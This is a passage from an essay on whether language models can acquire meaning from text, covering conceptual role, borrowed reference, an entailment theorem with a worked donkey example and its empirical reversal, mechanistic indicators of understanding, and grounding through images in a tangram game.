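### Conceptual role and borrowed reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns, and a person who understands it knows that a unicorn is an animal, has one horn and appears in legends. A language model could learn such relations from text. One objection is that the same relations may fit more than one world. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they don't think meaning requires reference to anything outside language.

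Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that meaning involves reference but dispute that training text is mere form. They draw on externalism, the view of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that a word's reference depends partly on its history in a community, not only on what the speaker knows. A student who has never met Hans Kamp may wrongly believe that he wrote SHRDLU. The belief is still about Kamp because the student got the name from people whose use of it goes back to him. The word "donkey" on the octopus's cable likewise came from people who had seen donkeys, whereas ripples in the sand that happened to spell "donkey" would refer to nothing.

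This reply needs an account of what it takes to join a community of speakers. A photocopier also reproduces words that have the right history, but few people would say it refers to anything. Perhaps a speaker must intend to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model has such intentions. Borrowed reference also requires very little understanding. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still refer to elms.

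Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that language models rely on connections that people have already made. They conclude that the models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. Their analysis uses category theory, in which arrows represent processes that can follow one another, to compare a human route with one that uses a language model. On the human route, a person in a given situation consults texts and interprets them to arrive at propositions about the world. On the other route, the person writes a prompt, a language model produces an output, and the person interprets the output. The analysis also gives people an arrow for direct experience of the world, which the language model's route lacks.

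The output is successful if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition the person gets from it is one that an ideally well-informed person could get from reliable texts. Anything else counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. A falsehood that a reliable text supports does not count as one.

This is a usable standard for checking answers, but the diagram doesn't prove the conclusion about grounding, because Floridi and colleagues decided in advance which routes have an arrow for experience. Their real disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen is over whether a borrowed connection is enough. People rely on borrowed connections for most of what they read about, but unlike a language model trained only on text, they can connect at least some words to their own experience.

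### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also discussed a system that tries to learn what programs do only from reading code. Critics pointed out that code often contains tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. The assertion states that two expressions have the same value, and programmers mostly write assertions that are true. Merrill and colleagues investigated how much a learner could learn from such assertions. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of checks, it must assign each expression an internal representation. Using only these representations, it must then be able to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

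The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To find the code for "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and queries whether each one has the same value as "2+2", stopping at the first that does, such as "4". That string's position in the order becomes the code. "1+3" gets the same code, so the learner will treat the two as equal.

Variables can make the task impossible. Merrill and colleagues constructed programs that check whether a number n is less than M, where M is a secret number that may be infinite. If the learner has asked about every n up to 1,000 and each was less than M, M could still be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check would fail at 1,001. The same uncertainty remains after any finite number of questions.

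The proof is correct, but it depends on hiding M. Someone who could run the programs without ever seeing M would face the same difficulty, so the learner's failure doesn't come from lacking senses or a body. The standard is also strict, since a single mistake anywhere counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A limit of a million would take about 20 questions. They point out that pronouns also take different values in different contexts, but they don't claim to have proved anything about natural language.

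### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

Bender and Koller claimed that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen replied that people's reasons for speaking affect what they say. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails it. An ideal language model, whose probabilities are exactly right, would therefore give the second sentence a low probability after the first.

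If p is the probability that a text begins in a certain way, and $ marks the end of a text, their theorem states that x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left side compares how often speakers who have said x go on to say y with how often they stop. The right side compares how often speakers who have said y repeat it with how often they stop. If x entails y, adding y to x is exactly as pointless as saying y twice.

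The theorem assumes that speakers follow a simple version of the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. They say only what they believe, they prefer informative sentences, and they avoid unnecessary effort. The listener takes in everything immediately, so repetition never helps. For a speaker who believes that the world is w, the probability of saying z is proportional to

exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)),

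where I(z; w) is the increase in the log of the listener's probability for w, c(z) is the cost of saying z, and α is the weight the speaker gives to information.

Suppose Pedro owns a grey donkey (w₁), a brown donkey (w₂) or no donkey (w₃), and a third of speakers believe each of these. A speaker can say G ("Pedro owns a grey donkey") or D ("Pedro owns a donkey"), or stop. Let α be 1, and let each sentence carry a penalty that halves its weight, with no penalty for stopping. The listener initially gives each world a probability of 1/3.

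For a speaker who believes w₁, saying G raises the listener's probability for w₁ from 1/3 to 1. That is a factor of 3, so G has a weight of 3 × ½ = 1.5. Saying D raises the probability only to 1/2, so D has a weight of 1.5 × ½ = 0.75. Stopping has a weight of 1. The speaker therefore says G with probability 1.5/3.25 = 0.4615. After that, neither sentence is news, so each has a weight of ½ against 1 for stopping, and the speaker adds D with probability 0.25. Since a third of speakers believe w₁, p(GD) = 0.4615 × 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.0385. The same method gives the other probabilities:

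| x | y | p(xy) / p(x$) | p(yy) / p(y$) | Does x entail y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | D | 0.0385 / 0.0769 = 0.50 | 0.0630 / 0.1260 = 0.50 | yes |
| D | G | 0.0308 / 0.1260 = 0.24 | 0.0385 / 0.0769 = 0.50 | no |

Anyone who knew only these probabilities, and not what G and D mean, could work out that G entails D and not the reverse.

The theorem needed a correction. The equation always holds when x entails y, but it doesn't quite guarantee entailment. If x doesn't entail y, some speakers who have said x believe that y is false and won't say it. Others believe that y is true and informative, which makes them more likely to say it. These two effects can cancel out, so that the equation holds anyway. Merrill and colleagues warn in an erratum that this can happen with sentences that nearly contradict each other.

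Even the corrected result is hard to use. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences by counting how often they occur would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy), the probability of a sentence followed by itself, accurate, because people rarely say the same thing twice in a row.

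The theorem also does not answer the octopus argument about reference. If the speakers had used the same words to talk about the numbers 1, 2 and 3, their texts would have had the same probabilities.

### The prediction comes out backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They took logarithms of the equation to get a score,

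log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$),

which should be zero when x entails y. They expected the other pairs to score higher on the whole, because new information is more worth saying than a redundant sentence. But on four general entailment datasets, the entailed pairs had the higher scores. The reversed test did better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. It also worked better for language models that were better at predicting text. The original direction held for sentences that tested "and" and "or", and mostly for those that tested numbers.

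One possible reason is that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. For example, one reviewer complained about a beer with a lemon in it and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Merrill and colleagues took passages of six consecutive sentences and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They found this in at least 0.24% of passages from Wikipedia and 1.88% from a collection of news articles. They estimated that ideal speakers would do this less than once in 10,000 sentences. About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

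People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If that were why the test reversed, repeating x several times in the test should have restored the original direction, but it didn't. Merrill and colleagues think explanations are a more promising answer, because a speaker may give reasons precisely so that a conclusion will be easy to accept, even though the conclusion adds nothing new. Segmented DRT allows for this, since a sentence that rules out no possible worlds can still have a place in the structure of a text. Merrill and colleagues admit, though, that their account doesn't yet predict which constructions will reverse the test.

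There are two other reasons to interpret the reversal cautiously. First, the theorem predicts that entailed pairs will score zero, but not that other pairs will score higher. In the example about Pedro, D does not entail G, and the score is log(0.24/0.50), which is below zero. Speakers who believed that the donkey was grey would probably have said so at once, so those who start with D seldom continue with G. So even ideal speakers can produce the reversed pattern. Second, in real datasets, an entailed sentence often shares words and subject matter with the text before it, which could raise its probability even if the model has no grasp of entailment. The comparison with sentence length doesn't rule this out.

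The experiment shows that the probabilities contain information related to entailment, but it is weaker evidence that language models acquired that information in the way the theorem describes.

### Understanding by degrees

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They look for this inside the network and distinguish three levels:

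- Conceptual understanding: a single internal representation brings together different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the network connects its representations to reflect particular facts, and keeps up with changes.
- Principled understanding: the network replaces a collection of memorised cases with a compact rule that covers them.

Their main example of the conceptual level is a pattern of activation that researchers at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its strongest values only when the input included the bridge. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the pattern evidently affects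 what Claude writes.

A defender of conceptual role would want this sort of evidence, because it shows one representation playing a consistent role across many contexts. The evidence from the box experiments on the middle level is more mixed. Some networks tracked an object's removal by tagging the object as gone, which works only in simple texts. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures. They argue that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same network, so it makes more sense to ask how a language model performs a particular task than whether it understands in general.

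None of this settles whether the pattern refers to the bridge. The octopus might develop a similar pattern for a bridge that the speakers often mention. But Claude's pattern also responds to pictures, and the bridge itself partly determines how a photograph of it looks.

### What images and action add

The premise that language models learn only from form doesn't apply to systems trained on images as well as text. Searle considered a similar reply, in which the program controls a robot with a camera, and thought the camera would only give the person in the room more symbols to match. An externalist can answer that these symbols depend on the things in front of the camera, which is the kind of connection an external anchor needs.

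*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a small system of this kind, built for a game with 12 abstract figures called tangrams. One player describes a figure, and the program, as the second player, has to pick it out. It searches the web for the key words of the description plus "tangram figure", downloads seven images and compares their shapes with the 12 figures.

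The program keeps three sets of pairings between descriptions and figures: accepted, possible and ruled out. In Bingham's example, "lady facing right diamond head" fits figures A and C. "Pointy feet" then fits only A, so the program accepts that pairing. As in Heim's theory, each description updates the listener's information. An accepted pairing also resembles one of Kamp's external anchors, except that it leads to an image file that the programmer supplied.

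The program picked the right figure from a single description 41.7% of the time. But the web search sometimes returned a near-copy of the target, which made the task too easy. When Bingham removed images that closely resembled any of the figures, accuracy fell to 29.2%, compared with 77–80% for people and 8.3% for guessing. This suggests the images carry some usable information about what the descriptions refer to. This result doesn't test the dynamic semantics, because a single description leaves nothing to combine.

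Even a program with excellent vision could not interpret some descriptions without remembering the conversation. For example, "the sitting one" may be a name that the players settled on in an earlier round, when several figures could be described as sitting.

Bingham's program works from recorded games and can't ask questions. It gets no feedback on whether its choices are correct, and it can't withdraw a pairing it has accepted. A player who could point to a figure and ask "This one?" would have a chance to correct a mistake. Outside the game, action provides the same chance. A robot that reaches for a cup and closes its hand on empty air learns that its information about the cup is wrong. SHRDLU could act too, but its arm and blocks were simulated, so nothing outside the computer could correct it.

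### Reference without inference, and the reverse

The octopus argument is strongest when it concerns reference. Unless externalists are right that reference comes with the words, text alone doesn't connect "donkey" to donkeys. But most of what DRT describes doesn't depend on that connection. "It" in "It is grey" cannot refer back to "a donkey" after "Pedro doesn't own a donkey", whether "donkey" stands for an animal or for the number 3. Neither the entailment from "Pedro owns a grey donkey" to "Pedro owns a donkey" nor the difference between a narration and an explanation depends on what the words refer to.

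The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a language model to fail the tests of pronouns, presuppositions and discourse relations, and a perfect score on those tests would not answer the argument. A camera, in turn, could connect "the pill" to the right pill without helping a system work out which pill remains after someone removes the other one.

Knowledge of the world, such as what Winograd's example requires about councils and demonstrators, falls in between. Most people learn such things from other people's words, and the octopus could learn them from the messages on the cable.
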